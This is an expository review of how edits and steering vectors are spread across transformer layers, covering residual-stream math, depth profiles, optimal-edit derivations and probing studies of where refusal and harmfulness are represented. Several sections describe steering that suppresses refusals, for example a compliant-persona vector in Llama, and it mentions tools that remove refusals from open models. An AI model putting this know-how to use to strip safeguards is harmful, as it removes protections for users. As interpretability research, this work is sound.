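# Layer-weighted and uniform edits in transformers, and what they show about where behaviours are located

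## What it means to spread an edit over layers

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Nearly all of today's models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. The layers share one design but have different learned numbers, called weights. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96 layers. Researchers often experiment on open models, whose weights anyone can download, and many of these have around 30 layers.

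People often want to change one thing about a trained model and leave the rest alone. They may want to correct a fact, make the model more honest, or make it refuse a kind of request it used to answer. They can edit the weights or change the model's activations while it runs. Either way, they have to decide how strongly to edit each layer. They can edit one layer, edit all layers equally, or make the edit strongest at one layer and gradually weaker on either side.

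Varying an edit's strength by layer assumes localisation, the claim that a behaviour depends on some parts of a model more than on others. For example, someone who applies an honesty edit most strongly in the middle layers is assuming that honesty depends mostly on those layers. Released tools for removing refusals from open models already weight their edits by layer.

### Layers that add to a running total

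Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, and the MLP part (a multi-layer perceptron, a small network of its own) transforms the information at each token separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the picture of how these parts fit together that most later work uses. Every token has a running vector, the residual stream. Each part of each layer takes its input from that vector, computes something, and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as two steps, where hₗ is the stream after layer l:

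h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

Each layer adds its output to the stream in turn, so the final stream is the token's original embedding plus everything the layers have added.

Whatever one layer adds to the residual stream stays there for all later layers to use, unless one of them cancels it. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some attention heads (the units that work in parallel inside an attention part) and some MLP neurons cancel information in the stream by writing the negative of what they read from it. An edit at layer 10 of a 32-layer model can therefore be used or cancelled by any of the 22 layers after it.

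The sum can mislead, though. Layer 20 computes its term from a stream that already contains the output of layers 1 to 19, so a change at layer 10 also alters the terms of all the layers above it. The formula also leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each part takes its input, so a vector of a given length has less effect the longer the stream vector is.

### Weight edits, steering, and how one turns into the other

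A weight edit is a lasting change to the model's parameters. If Wₗ is a weight matrix in layer l, the edited matrix is

W′ₗ = Wₗ + wₗΔₗ

Here Δₗ is the direction of the change and wₗ is a single number, its strength. Δₗ may be, for example, a small correction computed to overwrite one fact, or a task vector, which is a model's weights after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) minus its weights before. The list of strengths from w₁ to the last layer is the edit's depth profile.

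Steering leaves the weights unchanged and adds a vector to the residual stream during the run:

h′ₗ = hₗ + wₗvₗ

*Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) describes the usual way to compute vₗ, which is to run the model on two sets of prompts, one showing the wanted behaviour and one showing its opposite, and take the difference between the average activations (the internal vectors the model computes). For honesty, one set might contain instructions to answer truthfully and the other instructions to lie.

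Steering stops when the operator switches it off, whereas a weight edit stays in the file. Mathematically the two are close relatives, and the simplest case shows why. Take a weight edit of rank one, which means that Δ is a column vector b multiplied by a row vector aᵀ. Let o be the vector that the matrix W receives as input. Then

(W + w b aᵀ)o = Wo + w(a·o)b

The step relies only on aᵀo, a row times a column, being a single number, the dot product a·o. The edited matrix gives its old output plus the vector b scaled by w and by how well the input matches a, so it steers along b with a strength that depends on the input.

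Suppose we want to edit a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. We choose a so that a·o is 5 when the text is about the tower and 0.1 otherwise, and b so that it pushes the answer towards Rome. With w = 1, the edit adds 5b to text about the tower and a negligible 0.1b to a soup recipe. An ordinary steering vector would add the same amount to both.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, used this identity to search for the best possible edit at a chosen place in a model. In their experiment, randomly chosen attention heads often worked as well as the ones that looked special. Their model, Alpaca-7B, has 4,096 × 4,096 attention output matrices. A rank-one edit to one of these matrices takes 8,192 numbers, while choosing the whole matrix freely takes nearly 16.8 million. Wang and Veitch also point out that replacing a·o with a constant gives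 ordinary steering.

An edit of higher rank is a sum of rank-one edits, so the identity applies to each term, with its own a to match against the input and its own b to add. *Why Steering Works* (2026) reaches the same connection from a more general starting point, treating fine-tuning and steering as changes to a layer's weight matrix and its bias, which is a constant vector. Fine-tuning changes the matrix and sometimes the bias, while steering changes only the bias. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) describes a steering update as a rank-one weight update confined to a single direction.

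Turning a given weight edit into a fixed steering vector loses some accuracy. In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) use as the steering vector the rate at which the stream at a layer changes as the strength of the weight edit increases from zero. The rate differs from prompt to prompt, so they average it over a dataset. They also derive a bound on the part of the error that comes from treating the response as linear, and this bound grows with the square of the edit's strength. The conversion should therefore work well for weak edits but may not for strong ones. Much of the evidence on depth comes from steering, while the practical interest is often in weight edits, so I would treat a good depth profile for steering only as some reason to try the same profile on a weight edit.

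### Five depth profiles

The simplest profile is the single-layer one, which gives one layer the whole strength and the others zero. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) calls this the traditional way to steer, and notes that more recent work has succeeded in steering several or all layers.

A box profile gives the same strength to every layer in an unbroken range and zero strength to all other layers. The right width depends on the model. The cross-modal experiments used ranges of four layers in models with 28 and 36 layers, and ranges of eight in a model with 64, so that each range covered a similar share of the model's depth.

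A uniform profile gives every layer the same strength. *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses a nearly uniform profile, with one strength for all layers except the first and last, which it does not edit.

In a linear ramp, the edit's strength increases or decreases by the same amount from each layer to the next. A ramp reflects the assumption that later layers matter more, or less, than earlier ones, and it doesn't require choosing a layer to centre the edit on.

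The Gaussian profile is the familiar bell curve:

wₗ = exp(−(l − μ)² / 2σ²)

In a Gaussian profile, the edit has full strength at the centre layer μ, and the width σ sets how quickly the strength falls off. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, place the centre by default at half the model's depth. Deng (2026), in *GEMS*, places it at layer 14 of a 32-layer model, with a width of 3, and cuts the curve off below layer 9 and above layer 20. Box and Gaussian profiles are both layer-windowed, since they concentrate the edit on a range of layers, but only the Gaussian varies the strength smoothly.

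### What an equal budget is

One profile can outperform another merely because its edit is stronger overall. An equal-budget comparison rules this out by holding the total strength fixed and varying only how it is distributed over layers, but there is more than one way to calculate that total.

Take a model with 32 layers, numbered from 1, and a Gaussian profile centred on layer 16 with width 4. The strength is 1 at layer 16, 0.61 at layers 12 and 20, and 0.14 at layers 8 and 24. Near the ends of the stack it is practically zero. The 32 strengths sum to about 10.03, and their squares sum to about 7.09. A uniform profile with the same sum has strength 0.31 at every layer. A uniform profile with the same sum of squares has strength 0.47, which is half as strong again. Here is the same calculation for all five profiles, with a box that runs from layer 12 to layer 20 and a ramp that climbs in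 equal steps to its top at layer 32:

| Profile | Highest strength, same sum | Highest strength, same sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| Single layer | 10.03 | 2.66 |
| Box, layers 12–20 | 1.11 | 0.89 |
| Uniform | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Linear ramp | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian, centre 16, width 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The single-layer row shows how much the choice of measure matters. If edits are matched by their sum, the single-layer edit must be ten times as strong as the Gaussian edit is at its peak, and edits that large can easily ruin a model's output. Matching by the sum of squares requires less than three times the Gaussian's peak strength.

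The way the budget is counted can also favour spreading an edit over layers, independently of any evidence about where the behaviour is. Suppose nine layers respond equally to a push and their effects add. If the budget limits the sum of the strengths to 1, the total effect is 1 whether one layer gets all of it or each layer gets a ninth. If the budget limits the sum of the squared strengths to 1, editing one layer still gives an effect of 1, but all nine layers can each have a strength of one third, for a total effect of 3.

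Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, measure an edit's total size as the sum of its squared layer strengths, which they call energy. They derive the profile that produces a given effect with the least energy, and it makes each layer's strength proportional to that layer's effect per unit of strength. If the total were the plain sum of strengths, the best profile would put the whole edit on the single most responsive layer. So a bell curve is the best shape only if the layers' responsiveness is itself bell-shaped and the total is a sum of squares.

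Góral and colleagues found that a Gaussian profile beat equal-budget uniform and box profiles for honesty in two models, but they describe the budget only in words. They call it an energy budget, which suggests a sum of squares, but they also say the uniform version divides the budget equally over the layers, which sounds more like a plain sum. The difference between 0.31 and 0.47 could plausibly change how well the uniform profile does, though it is hard to guess in which direction.

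A third count would divide the length of each push by the length of the stream it is added to. Deng measured the stream's length in Qwen3.5-4B-Base, an open model, and found that it grew from 2.1 at the first layer to 84.7 at the last. A steering vector of length 1 is nearly half as long as the stream at the first layer and about 1% as long at the last, so a nominally uniform profile falls steeply with depth by this measure. Weight edits raise a similar difficulty because the matrices Δₗ may differ in size from layer to layer, so equal values of wₗ can make unequal changes.

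### Four assumptions behind a smooth window

A smooth window over the middle layers makes sense if four things are true.

Weighting an edit by layer assumes that some layers matter more than others for the behaviour, by enough to justify the extra work. Deng gives the usual rationale, which is that early layers organise low-level token structure, late layers refine the output, and the middle layers carry the meanings that are easiest to shift. *Steering by Influence* reports that its scores for which examples matter to a concept are concentrated in the middle layers. It suggests that stronger steering there would disrupt the model less, but leaves testing this to future work. Barez and colleagues are more cautious. They write that a model may represent refusal in a complicated way across many layers and components, and that a direction that successfully steers refusal need not be the only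 representation of it. Different behaviours could also depend on different layers, in which case finding the best layers for editing honesty would tell us little about which layers to edit for facts.

A Gaussian profile has a single peak, so it suits a behaviour that occupies one continuous band of layers. If a behaviour depended only on layers 6 and 26, the example profile above would give each of them a strength of 0.04 and put nearly all of its strength on layers that don't affect the behaviour. A uniform profile with the same sum would edit those two layers about seven times as strongly.

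**The layer where a behaviour is easiest to read may not be the best layer to edit.** Researchers often look for a behaviour with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from the activations at a given layer. Information persists in the residual stream, so a probe at layer 20 may be reading something that layer 8 wrote and that no layer after 20 uses. Barez and colleagues warn that even finding a mechanism and confirming that it causes a behaviour does not automatically allow anyone to control the behaviour. Instead of centring the window of edited layers where a probe does best, an editor can try many windows and keep the one that works best. Góral and colleagues did this, setting aside a quarter of their benchmark to tune the window's centre and width.

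**The contributions of the layers should roughly add up when the pushes are small.** Half a push at layer 12 and half a push at layer 16 should together do about as much as the average of a full push at each. Nettasinghe and Joseph build their method on this, but they claim it only for small pushes around a particular prompt, and they tested it on GPT-2 models, which are old and small. Larger pushes can take a model well outside that range. When Deng added three overlapping steering vectors at each of twelve consecutive layers, the length of the stream rose to 3.4 times its normal value, and the probability of the model's most likely next token fell from 43% to 11%. Deng deliberately made the test harsh by using three vectors at once and a strength already known to ruin the text, so a single gentle edit may behave much better.

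## Theory: how a change at one layer reaches the output

If the effects of small pushes at different layers roughly add up, an editor can calculate a good depth profile instead of guessing one. This requires measuring how far a push at each layer moves the output.

### From a push to its effect

Adding a small vector δₗ to the residual stream at layer l changes the target representation, which is the stream at a chosen later point, by roughly Mₗδₗ. Mₗ is a Jacobian, a matrix of rates of change. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number of the target changes as the j-th number of the stream at layer l changes.

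Mₗ is a product with one factor for each layer the push passes through. A layer adds its output to the stream, so its factor is I + A. The identity matrix I passes the push along unchanged, and A is the layer's own response to it. With two layers still to go,

M = (I + A₂)(I + A₁) = I + A₁ + A₂ + A₂A₁

Each of the four terms is a route to the target. One runs straight along the residual stream, two pass through a single layer, and one passes through both layers in turn. With ten layers remaining, there are 1,024 routes. *AG-REPA* (2026), which writes out the same product for an audio model, argues that a push at an early layer can have a large effect because it passes through more of the network. It also cautions that the product may amplify, preserve or shrink a given push.

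Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed these factors exactly for three open models on 1,000 text samples and multiplied them together. They summarise the product by its effective rank, roughly the number of directions that carry most of what gets through. In Llama 3.1 8B, whose stream has 4,096 dimensions, the effective rank is about 436 for a push that passes through only the last layer and 6.7 for one that passes through all 32. Training causes most of this narrowing. In OLMo 3 7B, the effective rank for the whole stack was about 326 before training and about 42 after. However, they ran each layer on a single token in isolation, so the factors leave out anything that attention carries between tokens.

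A layer's sensitivity therefore depends on the direction of the change. Two changes of equal length at layer 1 can have very different effects on the output, depending on whether they lie along the few directions that persist through the later layers.

### The smallest edit that produces a given change

Let R be the change the editor wants in the target representation. The pushes must then satisfy

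Σ Mₗδₗ = R

Many combinations of pushes do. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *CAKE*, a paper on editing facts, choose the combination that minimises

½ Σ ‖δₗ‖² / wₗ

In this formula wₗ is the priority that the editor gives to layer l, whereas in the previous section it was the strength of the edit. When a layer has high priority, changes to it are penalized only lightly.

The standard way to minimise something under a constraint is to introduce a Lagrange multiplier, here a vector λ that puts a price on each component of R. Setting the derivative with respect to δₗ to zero gives

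δₗ / wₗ − Mₗᵀλ = 0, so δₗ = wₗMₗᵀλ

Putting this back into the constraint gives (Σⱼ wⱼMⱼMⱼᵀ)λ = R. Solving for λ and substituting once more gives the answer:

δₗ = wₗMₗᵀ(Σⱼ wⱼMⱼMⱼᵀ)⁻¹R

The transposed matrix Mₗᵀ turns the edit at each layer towards the directions that best reach the target from that layer. These directions generally differ between layers, so adding one shared vector at every layer and varying only its strength usually can't reach the optimum.

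The best profile also depends on R. For example, if a target has two components, and layer A can move only the first and layer B only the second, then the best profile edits only layer A for a behaviour that requires the first component and only layer B for one that requires the second.

If every Mₗ were the identity, the formula would reduce to δₗ = wₗR / Σⱼwⱼ. The profile would then be proportional to the priorities, so equal priorities would give a uniform edit.

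### Three layers, worked through

Take three layers whose sensitivities are single numbers, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, with equal priorities and R = 1. The formula then reduces to the least-energy rule from the previous section, δₗ = mₗ / Σmⱼ², where mₗ is the sensitivity of layer l. The squares of the sensitivities add to 3.5, so the best pushes are 0.5, 1 and 1.5 divided by 3.5. All four plans below produce exactly the wanted change:

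| Plan | First layer | Second layer | Third layer | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Equal pushes | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Last layer only | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| First layer only | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 4.00 |

The uniform plan's sum of squared edit sizes is only about 17% larger than the best plan's, although the last layer is three times as sensitive as the first. In general, the ratio of the uniform plan's sum to the best plan's is 1 plus the variance of the sensitivities divided by the square of their mean, so mild differences between layers are hardly worth tuning for. If the sensitivities of 32 layers followed the bell curve of the previous section, with centre 16 and width 4, the uniform plan's sum would be about 2.3 times the best plan's.

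Uniform edits do much worse when a push helps at some layers and hurts at others. If three layers have sensitivities of 1, 1 and −1, equal pushes must each have size 1 to change the output by 1, and their squares sum to 3. The best plan reverses the third push and makes the same change with pushes of size 1/3, whose squares sum to about 0.33. A bell curve has the same problem as a uniform edit because all its strengths are positive.

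### Sensitivity is not storage

The best profile follows how strongly each layer affects the output, and the layers with the strongest effect may not be the ones that store the behaviour. For example, adding a large enough vector for "Rome" to the final stream, just before the model turns it into a word, makes the model answer "Rome". This works whichever layer stores the Eiffel Tower's location, and it would work even if the model had never learned it. High sensitivity at the last layer is therefore not evidence that the model stores anything there.

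The residual stream can also hold information that no later layer uses. If attention at layer 15 has already copied the tower's location from the word "Tower" to the end of the sentence, editing the stream at "Tower" in layer 20 would have little effect on the answer.

Liu and Zhang use separate terms for sensitivity, Mₗ, and for evidence about storage, wₗ, which they compute from causal tracing. In the three-layer example, suppose tracing pointed to the first layer and the editor gave it a priority of 4 and the others 1. The pushes would become 0.47, 0.24 and 0.35, so the least sensitive layer would get the largest one. The plain sum of squares would rise to 0.40, which is higher than under the uniform plan. To accept that increase, an editor would need a reason other than the size of the changes, for instance that changes at the first layer carry over better to rephrased questions or do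 less damage elsewhere.

If an edit weighted across layers by a bell curve works better than a uniform one, that is mainly evidence about how sensitive the output is to edits at different layers. Concluding that the behaviour is stored in the layers near the peak would require separate evidence that the model normally relies on those layers.

### Two updates that conflict early and agree late

Conflict between tasks is another reason, besides edit size, to treat layers differently. In *LARV*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) study model merging, which combines the task vectors of several fine-tuned models into one model, and give a small counterexample to using a single strength for the whole network. Their example is a two-layer network, f(x) = W₂φ(W₁x), where φ is a fixed nonlinear function. Tasks A and B require nearly opposite changes to W₁ and nearly the same change to W₂. A single strength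 s scales the changes to both layers equally, so it can't suppress the conflict in the first layer while keeping the agreement in the second. Wang and colleagues conclude that the best strengths for the two layers must differ, s₁ ≠ s₂.

The argument also requires that the two updates do not cancel in the first layer. If the merger simply adds them and they are exact opposites, they do cancel, which leaves nothing there to suppress, and a single strength is enough.

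The problem does arise under other merging rules, some of which resolve conflicts by keeping only the updates with the dominant sign. Suppose the best change to the first layer is +1 for task A and −0.6 for task B, and the best change to the second layer is +1 for both. Such a rule keeps +1 in both layers. If we score a merged model by its total squared distance from the two tasks' best changes, where lower is better, the best strengths are 0.2 for the first layer and 1 for the second, with a score of 1.28. The best single strength for both layers is 0.6, with a score of 1.92. Plain averaging would have given 0.2 and 1 directly, without layer weights.

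The counterexample shows that layer-specific strengths can be necessary, but the need can come from how the updates were combined, regardless of where either task is stored.

### Where the approximation fails

The linear formula ignores second-order terms, which grow with the square of the pushes. This seems safe for small pushes. *Chaos in reason* (2026) tracked small disturbances to one token through a language model and found that their size at a given layer scaled as the initial size to the power 0.993 ± 0.007. Exact proportionality would give a power of 1. The disturbances grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last ones.

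Spreading a strong edit over many layers may not reduce the second-order terms, because pushes at different layers interact. Liu and Zhang bound the error by a multiple of Σ‖δₗ‖², and this sum is a quarter as large for four pushes of 0.25 as for a single push of 1. But the interactions can make the multiple grow with the number of layers. If each pair of pushes interacts as strongly as a push does with itself, the four pushes produce sixteen terms of 1/16, and the error is no smaller than for the single push.

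A weight edit at one layer can directly change how much a later edit adds to the stream. The Eiffel Tower edit in the previous section added 5b because its input scored 5 against a. If an edit at an earlier layer changes that input so that it scores 6, the later edit adds 6b. Liu and Zhang therefore remeasure the remaining change after editing each layer.

**Normalisation** makes strong pushes less effective than the formula predicts. Suppose the stream is (10, 0) and normalisation rescales it to length 1. A push of (0, 1) changes the second component from 0 to about 0.1. Pushes ten and a hundred times as large change it to 0.71 and 0.995, where the formula predicts about 1 and 10. A push along the stream's direction changes nothing, because normalisation removes length. Even a perfect linear map to the final stream would miss some of this effect, since models normalise that stream once more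 before turning it into words. *Silent Alarm* (2026), which uses such a map to study how models recognise danger, applies the final normalisation after the linear step.

Later layers also respond to a change at an earlier layer, sometimes by undoing it. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's contribution tended to point partly against the previous layer's, mostly in the first two thirds of the network. When they doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more.

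They then looked at which directions the next layer corrects. Among the main directions in a corrected layer's output, many had a response near −1 and others near +0.5. The next layer cancels a push with a response of −1, since 1 − 1 = 0, and enlarges a push with a response of +0.5 by half.

The factors I + A already include each layer's response to a small push, so the linear formula accounts for most of this. The formula fails when the response stops growing in proportion to the push. Patrawala and colleagues found that the correction starts to weaken once the earlier contribution is more than twice its normal size. They suggest this may be why steering often needs very large vectors, though they didn't test it. If they are right, sensitivities measured with small pushes could understate the effect of a large push at the layers where correction is heaviest.

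### Treating Mₗ as the identity

Calculating Mₗ in full takes a lot of compute, so in practice Liu and Zhang replace it with the identity, following earlier methods for editing facts. The identity keeps the direct route along the residual stream and drops every route through a later layer, including the corrections just described. Using it also assumes that a direction means the same thing at every layer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a paper on detecting hidden behaviours that fine-tuning added to a model, points out that the residual stream has no built-in set of directions, so each layer may store a concept along whichever direction suits the next computation.

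The Jacobian lens, which Barez and colleagues credit to Gurnee and colleagues (2026), averages the exact matrix over many prompts and token positions. This is a compromise between the exact matrix, which changes with every prompt, and the identity matrix. It includes the effect that a push has on later tokens through attention. The average may hide differences between prompts, and an average over ordinary text may not describe the prompts on which a model refuses or lies.

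Liu and Zhang tested the shortcut on GPT-2 XL. With explicit matrices, 99.79% of edits succeeded on one benchmark, against 99.63% with the identity, and 72.89% of neighbouring facts stayed intact, against 72.68%. The differences are tiny, but the edits covered only layers 13 to 17 of the model's 48. A push can't change much over five layers, so the result is weak support for using the identity across a whole model.

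They also remark that the identity underestimates the output's high sensitivity to later layers. They give no measurement for this, and it is hard to reconcile with their own definition of Mₗ, which takes the stream at the last edited layer as the target. For that layer, Mₗ is exactly the identity. The remark makes more sense if "output" means the model's final prediction, which is computed after the last edited layer.

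Fernando and Guitchounts compared the size of each layer's own response, A, with the size of its whole factor, I + A. In Llama 3.1 8B the ratio falls from 0.963 to 0.518 with depth, so the identity describes late layers better than early ones. This is some evidence against the remark but doesn't refute it, because a poor approximation can err in either direction. Still, it gives an editor little reason to strengthen late layers without first measuring their effect.

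## Probing: at which layers refusal and harmfulness can be read

To use the formula for the smallest edit, the editor must choose a priority for each layer. For refusal, the easiest evidence to gather for this choice comes from probes, because they require only labelled prompts and the model's recorded activations.

### Computing a probe and a difference of means

Take a few hundred harmful requests and as many harmless ones, run the model on each, and save the residual stream at every layer at one chosen token, often the last token of the prompt. Each prompt x then gives one vector per layer, hₗ(x). The usual probe is a logistic regression, which looks for a vector uₗ and a constant cₗ such that

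p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uₗ·hₗ(x) + cₗ)))

comes out near 1 for harmful prompts and near 0 for harmless ones. Researchers fit a separate probe at each layer, test it on prompts they kept out of the fitting, and plot the score against depth. A common score is the AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

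A difference of means, the usual basis for a steering vector, skips the fitting:

rₗ = (average of hₗ over harmful prompts) − (average of hₗ over harmless prompts)

In *HARC*, a paper on training models to refuse more reliably, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) use 300 prompts of each kind and rescale rₗ to length 1. Each prompt's score is the dot product of its vector with rₗ. They measure how far apart the two groups are with Cohen's d, which is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation within a group.

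The two methods can give quite different results for the same layer. Suppose the stream has only two numbers, which vary normally and independently within the harmful and harmless groups of prompts. The first number differs by 3 on average between the groups, with a standard deviation of 3 within each. The second differs by only 1, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The difference of means, (3, 1), points mostly along the first number, and a cut-off along this direction would sort about 71% of prompts correctly. A probe would put nearly all its weight on the second number, which varies less, and sort about 98% correctly. So a probe can score almost perfectly while using only a small part of the change in the stream.

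Probe scores are meaningless when the sample is small, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a flat boundary can separate twenty prompts perfectly, whatever their labels. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) fitted boundaries to ten prompts per category in Gemma-2-9B, whose residual stream has 3,584 dimensions. They acknowledge the problem and use the boundaries only as candidate directions, to be tested by intervening on the model.

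### Probing by depth since BERT

Probing by layer became popular with BERT, Google's 2018 transformer. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, found that its layers followed the order in which older language software processed a sentence: parts of speech, grammatical structure, names, who did what to whom, and finally which words refer to the same thing. The order held only on average, since BERT often revised an early decision using information from later layers. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), later work on models such as Llama and OLMo placed the shift from surface features to abstract ones in earlier layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds that common words rank highest among the predictions in early layers, and that later layers replace them with words that fit the context. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026)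 reports that, in models from BERT to current Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, early layers separate grammatical words from content words, a transition follows in the middle, and hints of meaning emerge late. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) only partly confirms that syntax comes before meaning.

If refusal followed this rough order, a model would detect harm in the middle layers, after computing the meaning of the request, and select the words of its refusal in the late layers.

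### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

A model that works as intended refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so a difference of means between the two kinds of prompt can't distinguish harmfulness from refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by collecting harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused, such as a question about how to "strangle options", a trading strategy.

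The researchers used the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. At every layer, they separately averaged the activations of refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones. They then used cosine similarity to check which average was closer to each exception, meaning a harmful request the model accepted or a harmless one it refused. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

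The exceptions mostly grouped by harmfulness at the last token of the user's request, at all layers of all three models. A harmful request that the model answered still grouped with other harmful requests. The exceptions grouped by whether the model refused at the last token of the fixed chat-template text that follows the request. This grouping appeared in early layers in Llama-3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama-2.

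A depth profile doesn't show this difference between tokens. Someone steering a model can choose which tokens to steer, but a weight edit acts at every token. Its effect could be limited to one kind of token only if the direction a that it matches against its input happened to pick out that kind.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the harmfulness and refusal vectors by adding them to harmless requests. In Llama-3, the harmfulness vector produced the most refusals at layer 9 (94%) and the refusal vector at layer 11 (100%). In Qwen2, the harmfulness vector produced the most refusals around layer 13. In both Qwen2 and Llama-2, it produced far fewer refusals than the refusal vector.

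To check that the vectors did different things, Zhao and colleagues asked the models whether a harmless request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. The harmfulness vector tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while the refusal vector mostly left it at "No". This is good evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separate concepts in the models, but much weaker evidence that they are located at different depths. The best layers for the two in Llama-3 were only two apart, and the researchers say they did not study the role of different layers.

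Chua and colleagues compared the refusal and harmfulness directions at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The cosine similarity between them peaks around layer 12 and drops through layers 20 to 28. An edit along either direction in the middle layers would therefore also move the other, while a late edit could move one with little effect on the other.

The pattern doesn't hold in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the cosine between the two directions stays at 0.05 to 0.17 through most of the network and rises sharply only at layer 28. Yet the same paper's comparison of five model families lists Qwen among those whose directions are most entangled, which is hard to reconcile with such low cosines. Chua and colleagues also computed both directions from the same harmful and harmless prompts and changed only the token, so part of the angle between them may come from the token rather than the concept.

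Their results across model sizes are more encouraging for reusing a profile. They combined the angles into a score for each layer, and the curves for Llama-3.1 8B and 70B overlap when plotted against relative depth.

They also looked for harmfulness in the tokens of the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, harmful answers strongly activated the matching direction from layer 8 to layer 28, about two thirds of the model's layers. This range is too wide to be much help in choosing the layer on which to centre an edit.

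### A late change at right angles to harm

Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and the major Indian languages, has 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18. Every layer except the first has a mixture of experts in place of the MLP, so each token passes through a few of many small networks. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) computed a harm axis for this model from harmful and harmless prompts, and a separate refusal direction from answers that refused and answers that complied.

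Refused and answered runs are furthest apart along the harm axis at layer 9, where Cohen's d is 0.95. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed, a refused run scores higher than an answered one about 75% of the time. Kompella and Mahajan call this separation a weak signal.

The change in the residual stream that accompanies refusal grows in length from 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18. It is nearly at right angles to the harm axis at every layer, with an absolute cosine of at most 0.10. Someone choosing where to edit would centre the window at layer 9 if they went by the harm axis, but would choose the last layer if they went by the length of this change.

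However, the late peak may partly reflect growth in the stream itself, because these are raw lengths. The change that accompanies refusal in Sarvam grows about 37-fold between layers 4 and 18, and the whole stream grew about 40-fold with depth in the model that Deng measured. Kompella and Mahajan also mention that the stream at layer 18 is unusually long. Dividing each change by the length of the stream at that layer might flatten the curve considerably.

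Next they tested whether the harm axis drives refusal within a single pass through the model. They added it at layer 10 and followed the log-probability of a refusal word through the later layers, using the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the stream at an earlier layer. The table gives the change from the unsteered run, in natural-log units:

| Layer | Change in log-probability |
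|---|---|
| 10 | +1.70 |
| 12 | +1.62 |
| 14 | +0.62 |
| 18 (output) | −1.31 |

Kompella and Mahajan describe the effect as decaying within about two layers, but by their own figures it is nearly intact at layer 12, and a little over a third of it remains at layer 14. It is clearly gone by the output. Adding the vector at several layers extended the affected range by only one or two layers.

Something after layer 12 must therefore counteract the vector or weaken its effect. Normalisation would weaken the effect somewhat, but it wouldn't obviously explain why the effect reverses. The corrections between neighbouring layers that Patrawala and colleagues found in other models are a plausible cause, though nobody has checked for them here.

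Adding the harm vector at every step of generation made Sarvam refuse 65% of the harmful requests in Indian languages that it would otherwise have answered, but only 4% of harmless requests. A random vector of the same length made it refuse about 13% of the harmful requests. In a separate sweep over layers, the harm vector produced refusals in 87% of cases at layer 5, 93% at layer 8, 80% at layer 10, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. The effective range includes layer 9, where the harm axis separates the runs best, but it also includes layer 5.

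Kompella and Mahajan conclude that refusal takes shape over the course of generation and not in a single pass. This may be specific to models that, like Sarvam, write out their reasoning before they answer. When such a model starts reasoning, a refusal word could be a very unlikely next token even if the model goes on to refuse. They did not test the claim in a model that answers directly.

Their analysis of the last layer raises a different problem for depth profiles. They estimated each part's contribution to refusal by multiplying its output by the gradient of the refusal score. At layer 18, the estimate was +9.5 for the mixture of experts and −8.9 for attention. An edit that strengthened the whole layer would strengthen both, and their effects would nearly cancel, so a single strength per layer may be too coarse there.

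### Evidence from the late layers

In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) start from a three-stage account that they credit to Lee and colleagues (2025), in which a model detects harm, gathers the evidence along a refusal direction, and expresses the refusal in its late layers. Zhong and Li examined the last stage in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using 313 harmful requests.

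Researchers made refusals rare in Llama by adding a vector for a compliant persona at layer 20, then tested at which layers removing the vector restored them. Llama normally refused 97.4% of the requests. Removing the vector at layer 18 left the rate at 1.9%, but removing it at layers 20, 22 and 24 raised the rate to 96.8%, 85.9% and 49.8%, respectively. The researchers infer that the persona acts on refusal in a late band of layers, after the model has computed the refusal signal.

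Two of these four results follow from the design. Removing the vector at layer 18 can't undo anything because the vector hasn't been added yet, and removing it at layer 20 takes it out just after it was added. The results for layers 22 and 24 are more informative. Removing the vector at layer 24 restores only about half of the refusals, so layers 21 to 24 must already have used it. This shows that late layers can affect refusal, but not that only late layers can, because a vector added at layer 10 might have produced a similar band just above layer 10.

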